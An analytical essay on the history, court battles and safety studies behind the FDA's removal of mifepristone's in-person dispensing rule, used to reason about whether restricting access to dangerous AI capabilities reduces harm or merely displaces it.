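# What removing mifepristone's in-person dispensing rule shows about restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities

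## Mifepristone, the in-person rule and the question for AI

The drug mifepristone ends early pregnancy by blocking progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. Patients take it with a second drug, misoprostol, which makes the uterus contract and empty. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone in September 2000, it required patients to receive the drug in person. It stopped enforcing this in-person dispensing rule in April 2021 and formally removed it in January 2023. Patients can now have the pills mailed to them after a consultation by video, phone or text. Researchers call this telehealth abortion.

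When the FDA lifted mifepristone's in-person dispensing rule, the tablet itself stayed the same. The rule was an *access restriction*, which limits who may obtain a product and through which channel. AI developers have begun to place similar restrictions on capabilities they consider dangerous. The mifepristone rule was in force for about two decades before it was removed, so researchers can compare outcomes with and without it.

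### The drug and its safety program

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy* describes the approved regimen, which covers pregnancies of up to ten weeks from the first day of the last menstrual period. The patient first takes 200 mg of mifepristone by mouth. One to two days later, at home or in another suitable place, the patient lets 800 micrograms of misoprostol dissolve in the cheek pouch. The patient follows up with the provider about one to two weeks after taking the mifepristone.

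Some patients should not take mifepristone, including those with bleeding disorders or an intrauterine device still in place. Ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb, is the condition that matters most to the dispute over access. About 2 percent of pregnancies are ectopic, and mifepristone does not end them. Without early treatment, almost 40 percent of ectopic pregnancies rupture suddenly, which can kill the patient. So before prescribing, a clinician has to establish how far along the pregnancy is and where it is. Much of the argument about the in-person rule is about whether clinicians can do this well remotely.

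Most prescription drugs reach patients with a label and no further federal conditions. For a few, the FDA adds a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, a set of safety conditions that the manufacturer must carry out. The O'Neill Institute, a health-law center at Georgetown University whose commentary favors fewer restrictions on mifepristone, counts about 70 drugs with a REMS among more than 20,000 approved. The FDA can require one if it finds that a drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks with the label alone. Manufacturers then submit periodic assessments, and the agency may drop a condition once the drug's benefits outweigh its risks without it, or to reduce the burden on the health system.

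The most demanding conditions in a REMS are its "elements to assure safe use." Mifepristone had three of them before 2023. The FDA's 2021 review, reprinted in the Justice Department's *Supplemental Excerpts of Record* (2023), lists them as elements A, C and D, their letters in the statute.

- Element A is prescriber certification. A clinician signs a Prescriber Agreement Form, which commits the signer to being able to date a pregnancy accurately and diagnose an ectopic one. The clinician must also be able to operate if something goes wrong, or have arranged for someone else to do it, and must make sure that patients can reach emergency care.
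- Element D is documentation of safe use. The clinician explains the risks, and clinician and patient both sign a Patient Agreement Form.
- Element C limited dispensing to certain healthcare settings: a clinic, a medical office or a hospital. This was the in-person dispensing rule.

Element C specified where the drug had to be handed over, though judges and journalists often describe it as a required visit to a doctor, and in practice it did bring patients into clinics. The FDA has concluded that the REMS need not also dictate how a prescriber assesses the patient, because a clinician can take the relevant medical history remotely. Anyone who credits the old rule with preventing harm has to say whether the handover itself prevented it or the examination that often came with the handover.

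Elements A and D are still in force. When the FDA dropped element C in 2023, it also began requiring pharmacies to be certified. A certified pharmacy must be able to ship with tracking, must dispense promptly, and may fill only prescriptions from certified prescribers. The FDA calls this arrangement a closed system because everyone who handles the drug on its way to the patient needs certification or authorization first. Mifepristone is therefore still restricted, and it is not available over the counter.

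### How the rule came off

The conditions of September 2000 were much tighter than today's. Only physicians could prescribe the drug or supervise its prescription, the limit was seven weeks of pregnancy, and the patient had to make three visits, for mifepristone, misoprostol and follow-up. Physicians also had to report hospitalizations, blood transfusions and other serious adverse events to the manufacturer, which passed the reports on to the FDA. Court opinions sometimes call these conditions a REMS, although Congress didn't create that term until 2007. According to FDA letters attached to the *Declaration of Noah T. Katzen* (2023), a Justice Department lawyer's court filing, the law treated mifepristone's existing restrictions as a REMS from March 25, 2008, and the FDA approved a formal one on June 8, 2011, citing the risk of serious complications.

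On March 29, 2016, the FDA loosened several conditions. It raised the limit to ten weeks, let nurse practitioners and other non-physicians prescribe, cut the mifepristone dose from 600 mg to 200 mg, and doubled the misoprostol dose. It also stopped requiring the second and third visits, so patients had to appear in person only to collect the mifepristone. Prescribers no longer had to report adverse events other than deaths, a change that mattered a great deal in court ten years later. In April 2019, the FDA approved GenBioPro's generic version and placed it under the same REMS as Mifeprex, Danco Laboratories' brand-name drug.

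During the pandemic, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists sued to have the in-person rule suspended, and a federal court in Maryland issued an injunction suspending it. Six months later, the Supreme Court stayed the injunction, which put the rule back into effect. Chief Justice John Roberts, explaining his vote, wrote that courts owe "significant deference" to politically accountable officials on public health. His vote rested on who should decide and did not settle whether the rule made patients safer. Three months later, under a new administration, the FDA made its own decision about the rule.

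| Period | In-person dispensing rule | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 to July 13, 2020 | In force | Conditions of approval, later the REMS |
| July 13, 2020 to January 12, 2021 | Off | Maryland injunction |
| January 12 to April 12, 2021 | On | Supreme Court stay of the injunction |
| April 12, 2021 to January 3, 2023 | On paper only | FDA chose not to enforce it |
| Since January 3, 2023 | Removed | FDA changed the REMS |

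The rule went out of effect, came back and was out of effect again within nine months. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker describes it as out of effect since 2020, but it applied again for 90 days in early 2021.

Formal removal of the rule was slow for procedural reasons. On December 16, 2021, after reviewing the published literature and safety data, the FDA announced that it would drop the rule and certify pharmacies instead. It then had to notify both manufacturers, wait for them to propose revised programs, and review the proposals. It approved them in January 2023, more than a year after the announcement. By then, patients had been getting pills by mail for over twenty months from mail-order pharmacies that held stock on behalf of certified prescribers. The approval allowed ordinary retail pharmacies to seek certification too.

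The date of the rule's formal removal is close to useless for measuring its effect, because a study comparing 2022 with 2023 would find that nobody enforced the rule in either year. The useful dates are in 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic was changing how people used every kind of health care at the time. The Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* caused another upheaval in June 2022 by letting states ban abortion.

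### The rule in court

*Dobbs* also shifted the dispute toward state abortion bans. Louisiana banned abortion with narrow exceptions, but clinicians elsewhere kept mailing pills to patients there. New York and other states protect those clinicians with shield laws, which, among other things, bar state officials from helping another state's prosecutors. In October 2025, Louisiana sued the FDA over the 2023 change. Its co-plaintiff, a resident named Rosalie Markezich, alleges that her then-boyfriend used her email address to order the pills from a California physician and pressured her into taking them. Louisiana says it was injured because mailed pills defeat its ban and because its Medicaid program paid about $92,000 in 2025 for emergency care for two women with complications.

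The first two rulings appear in Danco Laboratories' *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026). On April 7, 2026, Judge David Joseph, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, found that the state was likely to win and was suffering irreparable harm, but he left the 2023 change in place. He paused the case so the FDA could finish a new safety review. The agency now expects to complete the review by March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*.

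Louisiana appealed, and on May 1 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the 2023 change nationwide. The judges objected that the FDA had relied heavily on the small number of adverse-event reports after it had stopped requiring reports of most adverse events in 2016. They also objected that it had relied on studies of mailed mifepristone that the FDA itself said were not enough on their own to show that mailing was safe.

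The suspension lasted three days. Justice Samuel Alito put it on hold on May 4 in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (Alito, 2026). On May 14 the full court extended the hold, without giving reasons, until the appeal is over and the justices have dealt with any petition to hear the case (*Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana*, 2026). Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito dissented. Thomas argued that mailing abortion drugs is already a crime under the Comstock Act, a law of 1873. Alito argued that the manufacturers faced no imminent loss, because the FDA could still choose not to enforce the old rule if it were reinstated. His point about enforcement fits the rule's history, since the rule was on the books but had no effect for most of 2021 and all of 2022.

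A new panel of Fifth Circuit judges heard the appeal on September 9, 2026. *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone* (2026), a report from the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, says the judges doubted that Louisiana had standing, meaning a direct enough injury to bring the suit. Judge Stephen Higginson counted six steps between the FDA's decision and the state's Medicaid bills. The FDA's lawyer argued only standing and declined to defend the 2023 decision on its merits, which Higginson called "very unsatisfactory." The panel appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. The 2023 program remains in force, including its provision for mailing the drug.

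The FDA has also been losing to plaintiffs who want fewer restrictions. Clinics in Virginia, Kansas and Montana sued over the restrictions that survived, which require prescriber certification, pharmacy certification and a patient form. On July 23, 2026, Judge Robert Ballou, of a federal court in Virginia, ruled for the clinics. According to the O'Neill Institute, Ballou found that the FDA had wrongly excluded position statements from major medical organizations. He also found that it had kept the restrictions because it lacked evidence against them, although the law required evidence to support them. He sent the program back to the FDA for reconsideration but left it in effect in the meantime. A court in Hawaii had reached much the same result in 2025, a few months after one in Washington State found the FDA's decision lawful.

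The Fifth Circuit's May order and Ballou's ruling both found that the FDA needed better data for its 2023 decision, the first to loosen a restriction and the second to keep one. Both rulings are mainly about how the agency reasoned, though the appeals judges also said that remote dispensing would add to the risk of emergency visits, citing literature suggesting that such visits may be more frequent when the drug comes by mail. A good part of the disagreement is over who has to produce evidence when there is little of it, and more patient data would not settle that.

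### Lowering harm or moving it

The disagreement in the Louisiana case that matters beyond this drug is factual. Judge Joseph thought that mifepristone would probably keep reaching Louisiana even if he restored the in-person rule, as other illegal drugs do. The appeals judges thought that restoring it would help the state, because out-of-state clinicians could no longer lawfully prescribe the drug at a distance. The May order relies on a figure of nearly 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana with mailed mifepristone, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show what those people would do if the in-person rule returned. Some might continue the pregnancy, and some might travel to a clinic in another state. Others might buy pills from sellers outside the American medical system, and the FDA warns in *Information about Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy Through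 Ten Weeks Gestation* that it cannot vouch for those products. Harm or demand that shifts from a restricted channel to another one is called displacement.

The same question arises for AI models, which reach their users in two main ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, including by training away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Access restrictions can therefore be enforced only on hosted models. One such restriction is trusted access, in which a developer gives a capability, such as finding security flaws in software, only to users or organizations it has vetted, somewhat as the REMS limits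 mifepristone to certified prescribers and pharmacies. A person whom the developer turns away may give up, or may turn to an open-weight model, a less careful company or a method that needs no AI. The comparison with a drug is loose, since the REMS exists to protect the patient, while restrictions on AI mostly exist to protect other people from the user. But both cases require finding out whether restricting access reduces the harm or shifts it elsewhere.

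## Stating what the restriction should prevent and adding up its effects

The in-person rule could affect only some of mifepristone's dangers, so judging it starts with a list of what the FDA wanted it to prevent. Four harms recur in the agency's reviews, its lawyers' briefs and its critics' petitions: missed ectopic pregnancy, misjudged length of pregnancy, untreated bleeding or infection, and poor counseling.

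### What a handover could prevent

An ectopic pregnancy exists before the patient takes any pill. The danger is that the clinician misses it and the patient then mistakes a rupture for the normal effects of the abortion, since both cause abdominal pain and bleeding. A patient who comes to a clinic for the drug can have an ultrasound or a physical examination there, but the rule never required either. In 2019 the American Association of Pro-Life Obstetricians and Gynecologists and a second medical group petitioned the FDA to require both an ultrasound and a prescriber who is physically present. They argued that someone who consults a patient only over the internet cannot rule out an ectopic pregnancy. The FDA declined, replying in a letter reprinted in the Justice Department filing that no method of assessment, including ultrasound, is completely accurate and that the choice of method belongs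 to the prescriber.

The length of the pregnancy matters because the drug fails a little more often with each added week. Clinic staff can use ultrasound to correct the estimate when a patient misremembers the date of their last period. But a patient who has to wait for an appointment, or for a free day to travel, is further along when treatment starts, so the rule could also raise the risk of failure. The FDA worried about delay without the rule as well, because patients might lose time looking for a pharmacy that stocked the drug. Mail can also be slow. In one study the agency reviewed in 2021, a mail-order pharmacy got the pills to 82 percent of patients within three days of their clinic visit and to all but one of the rest within a week. A few days matter most to patients close to the ten-week limit.

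Heavy bleeding and infection usually occur at home, after the patient has collected the drug. The 2000 program made patients swallow mifepristone in front of a physician, according to *Mifepristone, preemption, and public health federalism*, but from 2016 they could collect the tablet and take it elsewhere. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting when the Supreme Court restored the in-person rule in January 2021, wrote that any complications would occur "long after the patient has left the clinic" (opinion available on FindLaw). Dispensing the drug in person can affect these complications only through what staff tell the patient and what emergency care they have arranged. The prescriber's agreement already covers emergency care, wherever the patient receives the drug. The 2019 petitioners also wanted the FDA to rule out mifepristone for patients without convenient access to emergency care. That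 condition would address this harm much more directly than a rule about where patients receive the drug.

The strongest argument for the in-person handover is counseling. When staff hand over the drug, they can explain what to do about fever or heavy bleeding and check that the patient has understood. They can also do this by phone or video, and FDA staff accepted during the pandemic that telemedicine could achieve the program's goals for counseling and documentation. Some patients may take in more from a conversation in person, which would be a real but probably modest benefit, though the FDA never measured it.

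### Why the FDA kept the rule and then dropped it

Much of what outsiders know about the agency's internal reasoning comes from *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone*, by Dilek, Rosen, Levashkevich and colleagues (2026), published in the medical journal JAMA. They obtained 5,239 pages of FDA documents from 2011 to 2023 through a Freedom of Information Act request and looked for the agency's reasons for imposing, keeping or changing each restriction. They concluded that cautious staff scientists had mostly led the decisions, that these scientists showed no ideological bias, and that political interference had little effect. This kind of analysis can establish what reasons officials gave, but not whether the restrictions worked.

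In 2011, the FDA approved the first formal REMS, which largely carried over existing restrictions. In its approval letter, attached to the Katzen declaration, the FDA justified the program by the need for qualified prescribers who can get patients to suitable medical facilities. It gave no separate reason for making patients collect the drug at a clinic.

Two years later, FDA leaders asked whether the drug still needed a REMS. Reviewers found that its safety profile "has not changed over the last 6-7 years," according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA document review details evidence-based oversight of mifepristone* (2026), a trade magazine's account of the JAMA analysis. They still recommended keeping the program, because few clinicians were familiar with medication abortion and because they expected distribution problems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2020)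 lists two reasons from the 2013 review for the in-person rule itself: patients could be counseled when they received the drug, and they would not be delayed by having to search for a pharmacy.

A steady safety record was weak evidence for either side in 2013, because one would expect it whether the rule was preventing complications or doing nothing. Everyone who had received the drug lawfully had received it in person, so the reviewers had no one to compare them with.

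The 2016 decision had the same ambiguity. FDA reviewers examined published studies and about 16 years of safety data and judged the rate of deaths and serious reactions to be "acceptably low." The agency therefore loosened several other conditions but kept in-person dispensing, reasoning that the safety profile had "not substantially changed." The Fifth Circuit later faulted the FDA for not evaluating the combined effect of the 2016 changes, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Memorandum Ruling* (2026) recounts. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision in 2024 because the doctors who had sued lacked standing, so it did not rule on that criticism.

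*Politics, Science, and the Future of FDA Drug Regulation*, a JAMA editorial (Ramachandran and Morten, 2026), describes two occasions when political appointees overrode FDA staff scientists to keep a restriction. The first, in 2015–16, preserved the patient agreement form. The FDA's later account mentions a memorandum from the director of its drug center. The second, in 2020, preserved in-person dispensing during the pandemic. That same year, government lawyers told an appeals court that the in-person rule reduced serious risks "in FDA's expert view," although the agency's scientists had concluded that it was unnecessary.

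In April 2021, the FDA announced in a letter that it would stop enforcing the rule. The letter cited four studies that showed no increase in problems such as hemorrhage or ectopic pregnancy, according to Healio's *FDA waives mifepristone's in-person dispensing requirement* (2021). The *Reproductive Health Researchers' Comment* (2025), which two University of California research centers submitted to the FDA on behalf of 263 researchers opposed to new restrictions, puts the evidence for the decision at more than 50,000 abortions. Nearly all of those abortions come from a single British study.

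For the fuller review of December 2021, FDA staff compared adverse-event reports from periods with and without enforcement between January 2020 and September 2021. Eight reports met their search criteria. Two described events that occurred while the FDA was enforcing the rule, and five described events that occurred while it was not, although three of those five patients had still received the drug in person. Staff could not date the eighth. They concluded that there did not appear to be a difference between the periods, but eight reports are too few to detect anything but a very large one. Most of the published studies combined mailing with a remote consultation, so they could not isolate the effect of handing over the drug in person. Many of the studies were also too small to measure rare complications.

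The reviewers treated missing evidence differently for prescriber certification. They found no study comparing prescribers with and without the required qualifications, and they took that gap as a reason to keep the requirement. They also cited a survey in which 24 percent of obstetrician-gynecologists who did not provide medication abortion said they would if the in-person rule were removed, enough to roughly double the number of providers in that specialty. The FDA saw this as another reason to keep certifying prescribers. The survey also suggests that the rule had been limiting how many doctors offered the drug, and so making some patients travel farther.

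### Adding up the effects

The FDA cited the burden on patients as a reason for removing the rule, but it did not estimate what happened to people who never reached a clinic. Its reviewers excluded data on waiting times and travel distances from their literature search because they wanted studies with direct safety outcomes. In its 2019 plan for assessing the REMS, the FDA had the manufacturers count certified prescribers, patients who received the drug and departures from the program's terms. Those counts would not include people who gave up or bought pills from an unregulated website.

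Other drugs' programs have also had trouble showing results. A 2013 federal investigation of 49 REMS programs, cited by Ramachandran and Morten, found that fewer than one in five met all of the FDA's goals and that nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the agency had requested.

A fuller accounting has four terms:

**Total harm = (people served through the restricted channel × their risk) + (people who go around it × their risk) + (people who go without × the harm of that) + harm done by deliberate misusers**

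The restricted channel here is the lawful supply of mifepristone. People who go around it might order pills from an unregulated seller or have a surgical abortion. In 2020 the government's lawyers argued that the rule was no great burden because patients could still choose surgery. People who go without continue the pregnancy and face the risk of complications from pregnancy and childbirth. The last term covers cases such as a man who orders pills to give to a partner who does not want them. This term is a side issue in the FDA's reasoning about mifepristone but would probably be the largest one for a dangerous AI capability.

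The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want the drug, and the harm counted is serious medical complications. Deliberate misuse is zero in both columns.

| Group | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Served through the restricted channel | 1,000 × 0.3% = 3.0 | 800 × 0.2% = 1.6 |
| Go around it | 0 | 150 × 1% = 1.5 |
| Go without | 0 | 50 × 2% = 1.0 |
| Total complications | 3.0 | 4.1 |

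The rule cuts the complication rate in the lawful channel by a third, but total harm still goes up. A researcher who followed only clinic patients would conclude that the rule worked.

The result depends heavily on how many people leave the channel. If nobody left, the rule would prevent one complication per 1,000 people. Each person who leaves goes from a 0.2 percent risk to an average risk of 1.25 percent, assuming the same mix of people going around the rule and going without. If more than about 95 of the 1,000 leave, the rule therefore increases total harm instead of reducing it. The result depends just as much on the risk outside the channel. If the 150 who went around the rule faced only a 0.3 percent risk, as they would have without it, the total would be 3.05 complications and the rule would make almost no difference.

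Even the improvement inside the channel may not mean that anyone became safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 people had a 0.7 percent risk from the start, perhaps because they were further along, while the other 800 had a 0.2 percent risk. The average is 0.3 percent. If the rule drives away those 200, the rate among the remaining patients falls to 0.2 percent, although no one's risk has changed. Researchers therefore have to count the people who left and also check whether the patients they compare were alike to begin with.

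### What counts as harm

The sum above counts medical harm to people seeking an abortion. Many people on one side of this dispute would instead count abortions as deaths. A Louisiana statute, which Judge Joseph quotes in his ruling, declares that "every unborn child is a human being from the moment of conception." In the invented example, the rule reduces the number of abortions from 1,000 to 950, and on this view 50 fewer deaths would far outweigh 1.1 more complications. Each person who goes without an abortion because of the rule adds to the harm in the first sum but reduces it in this one.

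Displacement matters on this view as well, because the 150 people who go around the rule still have abortions. It also matters to anyone who mainly wants states to be able to enforce their bans, because a patient who switches from a telehealth clinic to an unregulated website doesn't change the number of abortions that violate state law.

Louisiana's list of injuries includes the weakening of its abortion ban, Medicaid bills, and harm to public health, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. Some of the Medicaid bills are for complications that the public-health claim also covers, so adding the two would count those complications twice.

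People who value access for its own sake would count every long trip and unwanted delay as a harm, even when no medical problem follows. In 2020 the government's lawyers called a single clinic visit "at most a minimal burden", while the Maryland judge who suspended the rule thought that requiring one was likely a substantial obstacle during the pandemic.

Outcome studies of the rule cover only patient safety and access. They can help establish whether more patients are hospitalized with the rule or without it. Two readers could accept all the studies' numbers and still disagree about the rule, because one regards the 50 people who go without an abortion as harmed and the other regards 50 lives as saved.

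## Comparing patients treated with and without the in-person rule

The most direct way to test the in-person rule would be to have half of a group of thousands of similar patients collect mifepristone at a clinic, mail it to the other half, and compare the complications. Researchers have had to use less direct comparisons. Some compared patients treated before and after a government changed its rules. Others followed patients who got their pills by mail and compared the results with older figures for clinic patients.

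Serious complications are rare, so a study of several thousand patients may record only a handful. Some patients are also lost to follow-up, meaning that researchers never learn their outcomes. Someone who took the pills at home and feels well has little reason to report back, and someone who falls ill may go to a hospital that never informs the clinic. A study that loses many patients this way may badly undercount complications.

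### Britain before and after March 2020

Until March 2020, a British patient had to visit a clinic, have an ultrasound scan and take mifepristone there. By the end of that month, the governments of England, Scotland and Wales had allowed patients to take it at home after a phone or video consultation. *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no-test medical abortion (termination of pregnancy)* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compares the two arrangements using records from England's three largest abortion providers. It covers 22,158 abortions from January and February 2020 and 29,984 from April to June. Together these make up 85 percent of the medication abortions in England and Wales over the study period.

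In the later group, 61 percent of patients had a telehealth abortion under a no-test protocol. The clinician screened them by medical history and ordered a scan only if one seemed necessary. Patients received the pills by post or picked them up. The other 39 percent still came to a clinic for a scan, for reasons such as signs of a possible ectopic pregnancy or concern that they might be more than ten weeks pregnant.

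| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions | 22,158 | 29,984 |
| Average wait from first contact to receiving pills | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
| Treated at six weeks or earlier | 25% | 40% |
| Complete without surgery | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Blood transfusions for heavy bleeding | 8 | 7 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found before treatment | 37 | 39 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found after treatment | 2 | 10 |
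| Pregnancies that turned out to be past ten weeks | 0 | 11 |

Within the later group, 3 of 18,435 telehealth patients and 4 of 11,549 clinic patients needed a transfusion, but clinicians had sent the riskier patients to the clinic. Comparing all patients in the earlier period with all patients in the later one avoids that bias.

The clearest difference was in waiting time, which fell by four days on average, and many more patients had their abortions very early. People may have sought care sooner because of the pandemic, although waits in most other parts of British health care were getting longer at the time. The fall suggests that requiring a visit delays patients. But Britain dropped the compulsory scan along with the visit, so the fall doesn't show how much of the delay an American-style rule would account for.

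The result most favorable to the old system is the number of ectopic pregnancies found only after treatment, which rose from 2 to 10. After adjusting for the larger number of patients in the later period, the rate was about 3.7 times as high. If the two systems were equal, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12 times in 100 (P = 0.123), and the 95 percent interval for the ratio, by a rough calculation, runs from 0.8 to 17. The study therefore doesn't establish an increase, but an increase would be expected when fewer patients have scans, and 12 cases are far too few to rule it out.

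Some of the increase could have come from treating patients earlier, since a scan may not yet show where a very early pregnancy is. Aiken and colleagues argue that an ectopic pregnancy needs to be found before it does harm, but not necessarily before the patient takes the pills, which have no effect on it. Clinicians can also take unusually light bleeding after the pills as a warning sign. The study recorded no deaths or major surgery in either period. Ectopic pregnancy was much rarer among these patients than in the general population, at about 0.2 percent in both periods.

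The weakest part of the study is its follow-up. The providers relied on patients to call a 24-hour phone line and on hospitals to report serious incidents, rather than contacting patients systematically. Aiken and colleagues checked with the national regulator, which knew of no further cases. They also argue that any underreporting should have affected both periods equally, which is plausible but hard to verify because many people were avoiding hospitals that spring. Three of the five authors worked for the providers, one at each.

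A smaller Scottish study, which Aiken and colleagues cite, provides some support for the low numbers. It followed up all 663 of its patients, checked hospital records and found no transfusions. Finding no cases among 663 people is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.5 percent.

### How large an increase the British study could have missed

Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that transfusions had become more common (P = 0.557). The rate was 3.6 per 10,000 abortions before the change and 2.3 per 10,000 after it. A study can find no evidence of an increase because there was none or because the study was too small to detect one. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

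**Risk ratio = (7 ÷ 29,984) / (8 ÷ 22,158) ≈ 0.65**

The usual method works with the logarithm of this ratio. When events are this rare, its standard error depends almost entirely on the number of events, and the tens of thousands of patients without a transfusion hardly affect it.

**Standard error ≈ √(1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.52**

**95% interval ≈ 0.65 × e^(±1.96 × 0.52) ≈ 0.23 to 1.8**

The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about three-quarters to an increase of about 80 percent. This crude calculation doesn't adjust for differences in age or length of pregnancy.

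On a base of 3.6 transfusions per 10,000 patients, an 80 percent increase would be about 3 extra per 10,000. If all of them occurred among the 61 percent who used telehealth, that would be nearly 5 per 10,000 telehealth patients. A sizeable relative increase is therefore possible, but it would be very small in absolute terms.

This is reassuring only if the providers heard about most transfusions. If they heard about only one in five in both periods, the ratio would stay the same, but the largest increase compatible with the data would be about 14 per 10,000. The one-in-five figure is based on the largest American telehealth study, which found transfusions to be about five times as common as the British study did.

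### American telehealth patients after April 2021

The American study, *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), followed patients of three online clinics that served 20 states and Washington, DC. The project, known as CHAT (California Home Abortion by Telehealth), covers 6,034 abortions between April 2021, when the FDA stopped enforcing the in-person rule, and January 2022. The clinics used a no-test protocol, and 92 percent of patients had no ultrasound beforehand. Staff tried up to four times to reach each patient at each of two scheduled follow-ups, a much more active effort than in Britain.

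By the published estimate, 0.25 percent of patients had a serious adverse event, defined as a blood transfusion, abdominal surgery, an overnight hospital stay or death. Nobody is known to have died. Six patients had ectopic pregnancies, one of which ruptured and required surgery. The narrower British definition counted hospital stays only for serious infection, so the American rate would likely be higher even if the patients fared equally well.

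The researchers didn't know the outcomes of 1,580 of the 6,034 abortions, or 26 percent. Among the 4,454 with a known outcome, 15 patients had a serious event, or 0.34 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues reached 0.25 percent with a statistical model that fills in missing outcomes from patients' other characteristics. But 15 is 0.25 percent of 6,034, so the published figure is what one would get by assuming that none of the 1,580 missing patients had a serious event. The 0.34 percent figure is therefore safer to use.

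Even that figure may be too low. Some patients also received payment for completing three surveys about their abortion and any later care. Among the 1,600 patients with survey data, about 0.7 percent had a serious event. That implies that about 11 of the study's 15 serious events occurred in this group, which made up little more than a third of the patients with known outcomes. Patients with complications may have been more willing to finish the surveys, or the clinics may have heard less about what happened to the other patients.

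Upadhyay and colleagues tested how much the missing patients could change the overall rate of serious events. If those patients had ten times the odds of a serious event, an extreme assumption, the overall rate would be 1.1 percent. A milder assumption, that they had about three times the risk of the other patients, would also raise the rate, to 0.5 percent.

The study's other main weakness is that it has no in-person group. Upadhyay and colleagues instead compare their results with the FDA label, which reports a serious event rate below 0.5 percent in American trials where patients received the drug in person. The comparison probably favors telehealth somewhat, because 84 percent of patients in CHAT were no more than seven weeks pregnant and the clinics referred patients with risk factors for an ectopic pregnancy for a scan. Those who then chose in-person care are not in the study. The results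 are evidence about telehealth with careful screening, and they provide little evidence about what would happen if a clinic skipped it.

CHAT is the largest of the seven studies summarized in ANSIRH's *U.S. studies on medication abortion without in-person clinician dispensing of mifepristone* (2024). ANSIRH is one of the two University of California centers that submitted the researchers' comment to the FDA, and its staff conducted several of the studies. ANSIRH applied a single definition of serious events to all seven and found rates from zero to 1.5 percent. Together, the studies recorded 35 serious events among 7,427 abortions with known outcomes, or 0.47 percent. ANSIRH puts the rate for in-person dispensing below 0.5 percent.

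The combined figure shows no sign of a large increase, but the studies behind it differ widely in quality. They lost track of between 1.5 and 43 percent of their patients. The highest rate of serious events was 1.5 percent, in a study by Ralph and colleagues, where 3 of 204 telehealth patients had one (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.2 percent). Some analysts of insurance claims report far higher rates than any of these studies.

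### Separating the handover from the examination

In both Britain and CHAT, most patients had neither the examination nor the handover. Since the American rule required only the handover, a good test of the rule would keep the examination and change only the handover.

Grossman, Raifman and colleagues (2024), in *Mail-Order Pharmacy Dispensing of Mifepristone for Medication Abortion After In-Person Screening*, did almost exactly that. They recruited patients at 11 clinics in seven states between January 2020 and May 2022, under an FDA research authorization. Clinicians examined every patient in person, nearly always with an ultrasound, and a pharmacy then mailed the pills. The researchers know the outcomes of 510 abortions and lost track of only 3.8 percent, so missing outcomes are much less of a concern than in CHAT.

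Three patients, or 0.6 percent (interval 0.1 to 1.7 percent), had a serious adverse event, defined as death, hospitalization, transfusion or surgery. All three went to a hospital, where one received a transfusion, one received antibiotics and one needed no treatment. Grossman and colleagues attributed none of these events to the mailing. The study was too small to measure safety precisely. It could have detected a very large increase in serious events, but not a doubling of a rare complication, and like CHAT it relied on published figures for comparison.

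It also shows a delay from mailing that is not visible in the British figures. At the clinic visit, 71 percent of patients were no more than seven weeks pregnant, but only 51 percent were by the time they took the mifepristone. Three patients took the drug after the ten-week limit, although the study had enrolled nobody past nine weeks. A patient already at the clinic would usually get the drug sooner by taking it home, so the time saved in Britain must have come from skipping the visit.

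*Outcomes and Safety of History-Based Screening for Medication Abortion* (Upadhyay, Raymond and colleagues, 2022) compared patients who collected the pills in person with patients who received them by mail, when neither group had a prior ultrasound or pelvic examination. It used clinic records of 3,779 abortions between February 2020 and January 2021. Overall, 0.5 percent of patients had a serious event, and safety was similar with either method. According to ANSIRH, however, 43 percent of the mailed group had no recorded outcome, the highest share in any of the seven studies. Clinics also volunteered to take part, and those with poor results may have been less willing.

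Setting these studies side by side gives a rough picture of how the two parts of a clinic visit might matter.

| | Drug handed over in person | Drug mailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Examined in person** | Below 0.5% (FDA label) | 3 of 510, or 0.6% (Grossman and colleagues) |
| **Screened mainly by medical history** | Similar to the mailed group (Upadhyay, Raymond and colleagues) | 5 of 727, or 0.7% (Upadhyay, Raymond and colleagues); 15 of 4,454, or 0.3% (CHAT) |

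Serious complications should be more common in the right-hand column than the left if the handover prevented them, and more common in the bottom row than the top if the examination did. The table shows neither pattern. But the patients differed from study to study and there were very few events, so either could easily have a modest effect that doesn't show up in the table.

*Effectiveness and safety of medication abortion with vs without screening ultrasonography* is, to its authors' knowledge, the largest study to compare American patients who had an ultrasound or pelvic examination with patients who had neither. In total, 99.0 percent of the abortions had no major adverse event, and the rate did not differ between the two groups, even after the researchers estimated missing outcomes. Patients without tests more often lived in rural areas and more often got their pills by mail, so the study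 cannot fully separate the effect of skipping the examination from the effect of not collecting the pills in person.

### Ontario, where the records are nearly complete

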